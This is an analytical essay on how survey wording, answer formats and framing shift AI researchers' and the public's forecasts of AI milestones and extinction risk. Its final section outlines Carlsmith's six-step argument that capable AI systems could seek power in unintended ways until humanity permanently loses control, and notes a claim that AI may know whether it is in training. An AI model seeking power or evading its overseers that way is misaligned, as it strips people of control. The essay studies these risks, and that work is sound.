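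The dates in the table below for the 2016 to 2023 survey rounds come from Grace and colleagues. The dates for the 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

| Survey conducted | Even odds for every task (HLMI) | Even odds for every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
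| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the two dates has narrowed since 2022, mainly because both have moved closer to the present. In the 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys, respondents expected to wait about four times as long for every occupation to be automated as for every task. The newest figures come from 1,580 respondents, after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the organisers still don't know why the gap is so large.

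The occupation dates are also less firmly based on what people said. The fixed-years form asks about periods of up to 50 years. For people who answered it in 2023, any date after 2073 comes from extending a fitted curve beyond their last answer, and 2116 is 43 years later than that.

In every round of ESPAI, experts have put FAOL more than half a century later than HLMI, although the definitions suggest the two should nearly coincide. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon or a shop assistant does, which seems to amount to the whole job. Full automation should then be feasible by the time HLMI is, and perhaps earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. The FAOL definition itself calls the work of an occupation a "task", which leaves little room for jobs to contain something that tasks do not.

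A third way of asking gives a date close to the one for tasks. ESPAI asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in six years, the rest would take another 18 years at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, compared with 24 for every task and 93 for every occupation. The projection concerns a single area, and the last area to reach human level should take longer than a typical one. But it also assumes constant speed, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. The projection is therefore some evidence for the earlier date, but it is not conclusive.

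The reply to the argument for coincidence is that an occupation involves more than a set of tasks. A head nurse takes blood, writes rotas and talks to worried relatives, and a machine might do each of these better when somebody assigns it. But the nurse also has to notice what needs doing, decide what to drop when two colleagues are ill, and answer for that decision afterwards. A machine could therefore do every assigned task better than the nurse and still be unable to run the ward.

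But deciding what to drop is part of a worker's job, and the HLMI definition covers "every task", so the reply works only if respondents took "task" to mean something short and well specified. If they did, they were giving dates for two different events, and the gap isn't a framing effect. If they understood the word as broadly as the definition allows, they gave very different dates for almost the same thing. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable" in the preprint, and we can't tell from the survey which meaning respondents had in mind.

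### Explaining a gap of decades

The two sets of questions differ in several ways at once, and random assignment can't tell which of them causes the gap.

Only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". If people answering about occupations had a war or a catastrophic pandemic in mind, they would reasonably give later dates. Rough arithmetic makes this hard to accept as the main cause. In the 2023 results, the chance of HLMI had reached 20% by 2031, while the chance of full automation reached only 10% by 2037. Suppose the two are the same event and disruption accounts for the whole difference. Then

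10% ≥ P(no disruption by 2037) × 20%

so respondents would have needed to see at least an even chance of a major disruption to science within 14 years. They may have worried about disasters, but it would be surprising if they had worried that much.

The questions also differed in what came before them. Before dating full automation, respondents estimated when four occupations would become automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and dated that too. Someone who has just answered "80 years" for one occupation can't consistently answer 40 for all occupations. People answering about HLMI had no such lower limit on their answer.

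In the 2016 survey, respondents gave even odds that truck driving would be automated within 10 to 13 years, depending on where they had studied. For AI research, the figure was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. Yet respondents as a whole gave even odds that machines would surpass people at every task within 45 years, which would include the tasks in AI research. The gap therefore appears as soon as people consider a single demanding job, before they reach the question about all jobs. This counts against explanations that rely entirely on the phrase "full automation of labor".

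All occupations can't be automated before AI researchers' work is. Yet the average forecasts from respondents who had studied in Asia put the automation of all occupations 104 years away and that of AI researchers 109 years away. Averaging individually consistent curves can't produce this order. Unless skipped questions or poor curve fits distorted the averages, some respondents must have contradicted themselves within a few minutes.

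Testing the questions suggested two further possible explanations to the organisers. One is that people think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks, so robotics delays only the occupation date. Respondents' answers about which occupation would be automated last don't fit this well. The most common category in 2023 was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which does include a lot of physical work, came third with 56, ahead of management with 49. Respondents also gave even odds of a machine installing the wiring in a new house within 17 years. Many of them seem to have expected work like their own, rather than manual work, to be automated last.

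The other possibility is that people think the question about occupations includes adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and an economy may take decades to use what its engineers can already build. The instruction to consider feasibility might not overcome that impression. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupation date as requiring economic deployment, so even specialists who write about the survey can read it this way, though their description doesn't show how many respondents did.

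A survey by the AI company Anthropic hints that people hold jobs to a stricter standard even when asked about AI's ability rather than its adoption. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. But a person could expect the discovery first without contradiction, because it requires AI to succeed at one remarkable thing, while a job requires it to succeed at most of what someone does all week. Because the two questions are about different events, comparing the answers can't show how much of ESPAI's gap comes from wording.

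To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to change one feature at a time. For example, half of the people asked about occupations could be told to assume that science continues without disruption, and half could skip the four named jobs. Asking some people about tasks and occupations side by side would show whether they see a difference between the two. AI Impacts has reported the combined gap in four rounds, but has not reported an experiment of this kind.

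### Stricter and looser definitions

ESPAI adapted its definition of HLMI from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues changed "most" to "every", "as well as" to "better", and professions to tasks. They noted that surveys with less demanding definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. This assumes that respondents pay close attention to definitions. But ESPAI's own comparison suggests that the switch from professions to tasks may have made the dates earlier.

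In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked newly contacted researchers when machines would outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is easier than outperforming people at every task. The date for even odds was 2060. When Zhang's team used the same method to reanalyse the 2016 answers about every task, they got 2058. The easier milestone thus had a slightly later date, though the comparison is rough because AI progressed in the three years between the surveys.

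They also repeated the original, stricter question with people who had taken part in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. So in 2019 the stricter definition went with a later date, as it should. But the group was small, its dates were somewhat later than average to begin with, and the change in its forecasts wasn't statistically significant. The survey gives little reason to think that researchers adjust their dates precisely to a definition's wording.

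Very loose definitions may give very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The looser definition, which leaves out physical work, may explain only part of the difference from ESPAI's 2024 round, because the poll's sample is small and it was taken after nearly two more years of rapid progress.

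The form of a question may affect forecasts even when the milestone is measurable and leaves little room for competing definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers LEAP's eighth wave, from spring 2026. The survey asked about a METR benchmark that measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. When the survey began, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Asked for the year a system would reach eight hours, however, the groups gave medians of 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively.

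These answers are hard to reconcile, especially the public's. Going from 1.5 hours to 3 by the end of the year means one doubling in about eight months, and at that pace the best system would reach eight hours around the end of 2027. Reaching eight hours only in 2037 would require progress to become roughly ten times slower as soon as the year ended. Some members of the public may have expected that, but it seems more likely that many separately judged how much AI would improve by the end of the year and how far away eight-hour tasks were, without checking whether the two answers agreed.

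## Percentages, "1 in X" answers and example risks

Wording can shift a forecast date by decades, but it can change a small probability by much more. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the tournament's extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited through a website that pays people to take part in studies. When it asked for percentages, the median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he first wondered whether the institute could simply have asked random people on the internet.

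The institute then went back to the same people and showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in X in a "1 in X" chance of each risk. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

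### The size of the change

The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. An official who multiplied the chance of extinction from any cause by a world population of 8 billion would get 400 million expected deaths using the first survey and about 530 using the second.

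The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, so the ratio changed little. Respondents seem to have judged the relative size of the two risks fairly consistently while having very little sense of how large either one is.

The later figures are hard to take literally. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million for every period as long as the one from the survey to 2100, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. Half the sample gave a figure at least that low, and it seems unlikely that they all believed humanity would last that long. But people who abandon an estimate of 5% after reading a list of ten probabilities can't have held it very firmly either.

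### Two changes at once

The second survey changed the number format and added examples, so we can't tell which change lowered the answers. The same people also answered both surveys, instead of being split between them, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers had been too high.

To separate the causes, researchers would need to assign new respondents at random to four groups. The institute's two surveys correspond to only two of them.

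| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% (first survey) | Not yet tried |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not yet tried | 1 in 15 million (second survey) |

If people who saw the examples but answered in percentages gave a median near 0.0000067% (1 in 15 million), while people who answered in "1 in X" form without examples stayed near 1 in 20, the examples would be responsible for the drop. The opposite pattern would mean the format was responsible. If each change alone lowered the median by a factor of about 866, the two effects would simply multiply to produce the full drop, since 866 × 866 is roughly 750,000.

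The changes might also have little effect separately but a large effect together. Someone who has just read about lightning may want to give a very small number but balk at typing a percentage with five zeros after the decimal point. Either change alone might also be enough to bring the median down to one in several million. In that case, people would answer 5% only when nothing in the question reminded them how small a probability can be.

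Readers discussing the result online disagreed about what such an experiment would find. One thought the rare examples mattered more than the format and offered to bet on it, while another expected the format to have an effect even with very few examples. A suggested test would show one group rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group ordinary events as "1 in X", such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). This would separate the effect of seeing any examples from the effect of seeing very small ones.

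Karger said in the same interview that the institute had tried removing the lowest probabilities from the list, and that several respondents then picked the lowest number left. The examples clearly affected the answers of at least those respondents.

### Why the numbers might move

Anchoring could have distorted both surveys. A list that includes 1 in 10 million may pull answers down, but asking for a percentage also makes people think of a range, roughly 1 to 99, which may pull answers up. So even if people anchor on the list, that wouldn't show that their earlier percentage answers were better.

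Karger suggests that respondents who pick the lowest number on a list may be badly calibrated, but that they may also just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, they may not be anchoring at all, and changing the lowest example from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 would raise their estimates a hundredfold without making them more worried.

People's habits with each format could produce a similar result. We usually use percentages for chances such as a party winning an election, and "1 in X" for chances such as winning the lottery. A person who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely has to find a number that sounds that small. To many people 0.1% sounds tiny, while 1 in 1,000 sounds worryingly high, although the two are equal. Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an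 optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at perhaps 15%.

Rounding must play some part, because many people answer in whole percentages and the smallest above zero is 1%. But 1 in 15 million rounds to 0%, so rounding can't produce a median of 5% unless people are also reluctant to answer zero. There is good evidence that they are. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts*) reviews research in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

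It also describes an end-of-scale effect, in which errors near the end of a scale have room to go in only one direction. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% and misjudges by two percentage points can answer 2.1% but not −1.9%.

The first survey shows that people can give small percentages when they want to. The median estimate for AI-caused extinction was 0.001% by 2030 and 1% by 2050, a thousand times as high. Respondents may have expected AI to become dangerous only after 2030. Or, once extinction no longer seemed absurd, many of them may have gone straight to 1%, the smallest whole percentage.

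Karger's explanation is that most people can't tell very small probabilities apart, because daily life gives them no practice. Someone who says 2% may not know how it differs from 1 in 300,000. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, adds that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. On this view, asking people about extinction raises their estimates.

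If people lack practice, examples might correct their answers rather than distort them. During their interview, Karger tested this by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the true figure as about 1 in 50,000, so her error shrank from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4. Anchoring would have drawn her towards 1 in 300,000, but she went well past it because she used the example as information. This is only one person answering one question, and she knew something about how stings compare with lightning, while respondents had no comparable knowledge about extinction.

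### Scales in other surveys

Economists have studied the effect of answer scales under better conditions, with random assignment and quantities that people know from experience. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, asked about 1,300 Americans to divide 100% among ranges of possible inflation over the next year. The standard scale, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses, has ten ranges centred on zero and produced an average forecast of 5.56%. Moving the whole scale down by 12 percentage points lowered the average to −0.32%, and moving it up by 12 points raised the average to 8.15%. Inflation at the time was 7.2%.

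The negative figure partly reflects how the researchers had to calculate it. On the lowest scale, all inflation above 0% fell into a single open-ended range. Someone certain that inflation would be 7% could only put all their probability in that range, and the researchers then had to assume how wide it was. The probability of falling prices doesn't depend on that assumption, because zero is a boundary on all three scales, and it still shows a true framing effect. Respondents gave falling prices an average chance of 9% on the standard scale, 36% on the lowest and 3% on the highest.

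Becker and colleagues also had Germany's central bank try a smaller shift, four points upwards, in its household survey. Respondents who saw the higher scale gave falling prices about half the probability that others did. The same shift had reduced that probability by roughly a third in the American survey, but each group had only about 100 people, so the difference could have been due to chance.

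The effect did not carry over to later questions. Immediately after using the scale, the American respondents said whether they expected prices to rise or fall, then gave a single figure for inflation. Neither answer differed significantly between the groups, and at least 93 people in every group with a shifted scale expected prices to rise. Shifting the scale changed the answers people gave on it, but apparently not what they believed. The same might be true of the extinction surveys. Karger wonders whether the actions people favour would vary with the question as much as their numbers do, and testing this would be a good way to find out.

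Respondents used about six of the ten ranges however wide they were, so when the researchers doubled the widths, the average person's uncertainty (the standard deviation of their forecast) also roughly doubled, from 3.08 to 6.08 percentage points. People seem to have spread their answers over the scale they were given instead of working out where their beliefs belonged on it. If they treat probability scales the same way, they would give much lower answers about extinction on a scale marked 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in 100 million than on one marked from 0% to 100%.

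Other forecasts have proved more stable. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) collected predictions of the results of three studies in development economics. They randomly varied the size of the reference values shown, the units (raw or standard deviations), the input method (text box or slider) and the slider's range. Forecasts were generally robust to these changes, except that low and high forecasts alike were higher with wider sliders.

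The reference values in that study resemble the institute's example risks, and the choice of units resembles the choice between percentages and "1 in X". Its results are therefore a reason to doubt that giving example risks or changing the answer format always moves forecasts a lot. But the institute's examples ran from 1 in 2 to at least as low as 1 in 10 million, probably a far wider range than the plausible results of an ordinary experiment. Sliders are particularly unsuitable for tiny probabilities. On a 10 cm slider from 0% to 100%, 1 in 15 million is about seven millionths of a millimetre from the 0% end.

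A visual scale can help with more ordinary probabilities. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared a box in which people typed a probability, a line from 0% to 100%, and a line that showed a magnifier when people clicked on it. Both lines reduced the number of people who answered exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, especially among people less comfortable with numbers. Where the formats differed in how well answers matched people's health and behaviour, the lines did slightly better. A magnifier could in principle make room for small probabilities too, but showing people a range from 0% to 1% might suggest that the answer lies there.

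### Experts and superforecasters

In the online discussion, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants than among the public. Most of the experts had already formed views on these risks, so the question was less likely to shape their answers. Superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities, so a change of format should confuse them less. They had also shown they could use very small numbers, since their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million.

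A critic accepted all this but replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If the second format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, compared with 600,000 for the public, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 would become about 1 in 263,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 333,000. Both groups would look almost unconcerned. The experts would also be slightly less worried than the superforecasters instead of eight times as worried. The factors of 1,000 and 10,000 are invented, but no published measurement in either group rules them out. As of the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters.

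In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had thought more about the question gave higher estimates. This is some indirect evidence that high estimates don't come mainly from people who had never considered the question. But people who are worried about AI have more reason to think about it, and everyone in that comparison answered in percentages. Thinking about AI for years also doesn't give people practice in distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

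In the inflation research, however, Becker and colleagues found little evidence that the scale had less influence on people who were better educated, understood finance better or knew the central bank's inflation target. They also cite work by Glas and Hartmann, in which professional economic forecasters used only slightly more ranges when a survey halved the width of each range, and so appeared more certain. Few AI researchers forecast anything for a living, so it would be surprising if they were unaffected by a much larger change in the question.

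### Looking for a better question

In 2023 the institute announced research on how to ask about low probabilities. Morris describes two planned tests for leading forecasters with strong incentives. One would check whether their judgments of tiny probabilities contradict each other, and the other would measure their accuracy in simulated worlds, where researchers can find out the truth. The institute also suggested asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning.

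Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller estimate of a catastrophe's probability as though it were the larger one. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the announcement, replied that the errors are probably mostly overestimates, because people who mean 0.000001% are more likely to write 0.001% than the reverse. If he is right, governments that round up would be raising estimates that are already too high.

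Pinsent also suggested asking in steps. People would first say whether a risk lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and would then narrow it down. They wouldn't need to know anything about lightning. But a list of steps is also an answer scale, and some of the people who picked the lowest example in the institute's survey would presumably pick the lowest step.

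Asking for ratios is another way to avoid asking for a tiny number directly. If exactly one of three things will happen, and a forecaster considers the second four times as likely as the first and the third fifteen times as likely as the first, their probabilities must be 5%, 20% and 75%. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* notes that recent research has found an advantage in deriving probabilities from relative judgments like these. The public's answers about extinction suggest why this might help, since only the ratio between AI and all causes stayed roughly the same. But ratios can be converted into probabilities only when something fixes the scale, such as a list of every possible outcome or one event whose chance is already known.

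By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, was leading a large experiment on ways of asking about low and middle-range probabilities. Karger said some of these ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but the team had data from only a few hundred people and he didn't know whether the result would last. The experiment can measure accuracy because it asks about things with known answers, such as how often people die from various causes.

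It is harder to establish whether a method that works for lightning would also work for extinction. Karger proposes approaching the problem gradually, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past deaths are a less reliable guide to that risk than to today's, because technology may change it in the meantime. Forecasters have no past cases of extinction caused by AI to use as a guide.

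## How describing or dividing an event changes its probability

In 2023, AI Impacts described the event in ESPAI's extinction questions in three ways and showed each respondent only one. All the questions asked for a percentage, so the answer scale can't explain why the answers differed. Grace and colleagues report the following results.

| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
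|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction. Terrorists could also use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen, for instance. Extinction caused by losing control of AI therefore can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI advances in general. AI advances would seem to be a cause of any loss-of-control disaster, even though a respondent might blame people rather than AI, because without the AI systems there would have been nothing to lose control of.

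### How much of the gap could be chance

The standard deviations show whether two random groups would be likely to differ this much by luck. The standard error of the difference between the first two means is

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The observed difference is 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in fewer than one survey in 100. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 5.5 points. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points in the same direction (15.7% and 20.5%), but the groups had only 149 and 162 respondents, so the gap was just 1.75 standard errors and is weak evidence by itself.

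The medians make the effect look larger than it is. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of the people who saw the first description answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who saw the second. The middle answer was therefore below 10% in the first group but not in the second. Because many people choose round numbers, this difference of about four points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

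As with ESPAI's date questions, the comparison can't show that any particular respondent contradicted themselves. A real difference in means implies that some people would give a higher number to the narrower question than to the broader one, but we can't tell who they are or whether a few would change their answers a lot or many slightly. They might also correct themselves if they saw the two questions side by side.

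### The conjunction fallacy

Psychologists have studied this type of error for decades. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, start from the conjunction rule, which is that two things can't both happen more often than one of them happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. When other students had to choose which statement to bet $10 on, 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. Without the description of Linda's character, almost no one made this mistake.

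Tversky and Kahneman call it a conjunction fallacy when someone compares the two events directly and misjudges which is more probable. They call it only a conjunction error when separate groups judge the events, as in ESPAI.

The closest parallel to ESPAI is an experiment with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The average answer (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

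*Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the explanation that the first group took the question to mean a suspension without an invasion, because that group never saw an invasion mentioned. Similarly, ESPAI respondents who saw only the question about AI advances had no reason to think that it excluded loss of control.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens than to judge how likely both are to happen, and that the first estimate raises the second. Suppose a researcher sees a 25% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 40% chance of extinction or disempowerment if they can't. The chance of both is 10%, but the researcher may think of 40% first and not adjust far enough down from it.

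An experiment about heart attacks supports this account. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% chose the second option. When the question instead combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, the figure fell to 29%. This change removed the link between age and heart attacks without changing how common either was.

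A more charitable explanation is that the extra detail gives forecasters information. Those who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland may have learned from the question that it was a plausible route to a diplomatic break. Their higher answer could then be the better one, and the other group's too low because its members hadn't thought of that route. By the same reasoning, ESPAI's 16.2% would be too low rather than its 19.4% too high. This explanation is less convincing for AI researchers in late 2023, because two widely signed open letters had publicised the dangers of AI that year. Still, researchers who knew about those dangers might not have thought of them during a quick survey.

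Many AI researchers would probably notice the inconsistency if they saw both of ESPAI's questions, because they have plenty of statistical training. Earlier experiments that let people compare the options had mixed results. Tversky and Kahneman gave doctors lists of a patient's possible symptoms, and on average 91% ranked a combination of two symptoms above the less likely of the two, even though the list included both the combination and the single symptom. When the error was discussed later, most of the doctors who had made it seemed surprised and dismayed. But among social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the error about Linda in a version that made the comparison obvious.

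### Listing causes separately

Describing an event in more detail can raise its probability even if the detail doesn't narrow it. Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994), according to which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than an alternative B is

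P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Splitting a description into its parts usually increases its support. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the example of homicide (H), which is either homicide by an acquaintance (Ha) or homicide by a stranger (Hs). The theory assumes that

s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs)

The list may remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, or make them pay more attention to ones they already had in mind.

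Suppose a survey asks Emil whether AI will cause a global catastrophe this century. His support is 1 for "yes" and 9 for "no", so he answers 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose the survey instead asks whether AI will cause a catastrophe because people lose control of it, because terrorists use it to design a pathogen, or because automated weapons start a nuclear war. If his support for each cause is 0.6 and the three add up fully, his answer becomes 1.8/(1.8 + 9), or about 17%. He has learned nothing about AI in between, and the second question leaves out every other way AI could cause a catastrophe, so his answer should have stayed the same or fallen.

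Splitting the alternative has the opposite effect. If the question listed several ways companies and governments might prevent a catastrophe, and this raised Emil's support for "no" from 9 to 15, his answer would drop to about 6%.

Real judgements often break the rules of probability in the way the theory predicts. Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford University students and staff that certain students were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course that each had taken. Participants judged the chance of each major in separate questions. For any one course, the four answers should add up to 100%, but only seven participants had totals that low. Koehler and colleagues cite similar results for doctors and options traders.

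The totals also varied by course. A statistics course, which fits all four majors better than a physics course does, produced a higher total, although evidence that favours every possibility should leave the total unchanged. Similarly, if a year of rapid AI progress makes each kind of AI disaster seem better supported, people may raise their estimates of all of them, even those that are mutually exclusive.

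Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. In later experiments, listing typical examples of a category made no difference, while listing unusual ones lowered the probability people gave to the whole category. A survey that illustrated AI catastrophe with swarms of microscopic robots might therefore get lower answers than one that gave no examples.

### Equal shares among the options

Surveyors can prevent totals above 100% by having people divide 100% among a list of outcomes, but the answers then depend on how many outcomes are listed. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen argue that people start by giving every option an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Answers therefore move towards 25% when there are four options and towards 10% when there are ten. A three-scenario list, like the one LEAP uses for AI progress, would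 move them towards a third. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

The wording of a question can suggest a number of options without listing any. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich had published in 2003. In one of their examples, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so a person who knows nothing about that week's weather may start from a probability of one in two. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, so the same person may start from one in seven.

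In the 2003 research, people who read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter gave that applicant a median 40% chance of success when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested one outcome per candidate. Ding and Feldman repeated questions from this research with 603 American participants, many times more than in the original experiments, and found the same bias in most questions. But the effects were weaker, and they found no consistent evidence that the wording changed which of two options people chose when a reward was at stake.

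This may apply to an ESPAI question that asked respondents to assume HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, well below the 14.4% to 19.4% that people gave when asked about extinction directly. This is odd, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and assuming that HLMI will exist should if anything make a disaster more likely. A pull towards equal shares would explain the difference, since it draws answers towards 20% when there are five outcomes and towards 50% when there is a single yes-or-no event.

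But this can't have affected everyone equally. If each person had moved even a fifth of the way from their real belief towards 50%, nobody would have answered below 10%, but more than half the people who saw the first extinction question did. Its median was 5%, the same as for the worst of the five outcomes. A minority with high answers must account for most of the gap, perhaps including people who wrote 50% to mean they had no idea. The questions also differ in substance, because AI that falls short of HLMI could conceivably cause extinction, and a few respondents might not regard disempowerment as extremely bad.

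Each respondent answered both the five-outcome question and a question about extinction, so AI Impacts could check how many gave extinction a higher probability than all extremely bad outcomes combined. It can't compare each person's answers this way for the two questions about AI advances and loss of control.

### Steps that must all happen

Listing causes tends to raise an estimate because any one of them would be enough. Splitting a scenario into steps usually lowers it, because every step has to happen. For six steps, the probability of the whole scenario is

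P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

A person who gives each of the six steps a probability of 80% gets an overall probability of 26%, while a person who gives each step 65% gets 7.5%. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of about 3.5, although they differ by only 15 percentage points on each step.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument concerns AI systems that are highly capable, can make and carry out plans, and understand how having power over people and resources would help them. The six steps, which would all have to happen by 2070, are roughly these:

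1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage.
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power.
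6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Carlsmith's estimates for the six steps multiply to about 5%. When he tried lower and higher values that he considered reasonable, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If all the steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of 46% for a result of 1%, 61% for 5% and 86% for 40%.

The division into six steps is also partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but divides it differently. Carlsmith's third step combines whether AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones and whether such systems will seek power, while the review treats these as separate claims. The review also adds a claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are still in training.

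### Do long chains underestimate risk?

Critics argue that almost any event looks improbable when divided into enough steps. A sequence of steps covers only one of the routes to an outcome. Two particular strangers are very unlikely to meet, get on, move in together and marry, yet plenty of people marry somebody.

The simpler mistake is being reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If six steps each have a 99% chance, the whole scenario has a 94% chance. A cautious person who writes 90% for each step gets 53% for the whole, and each additional step would lower the result further.

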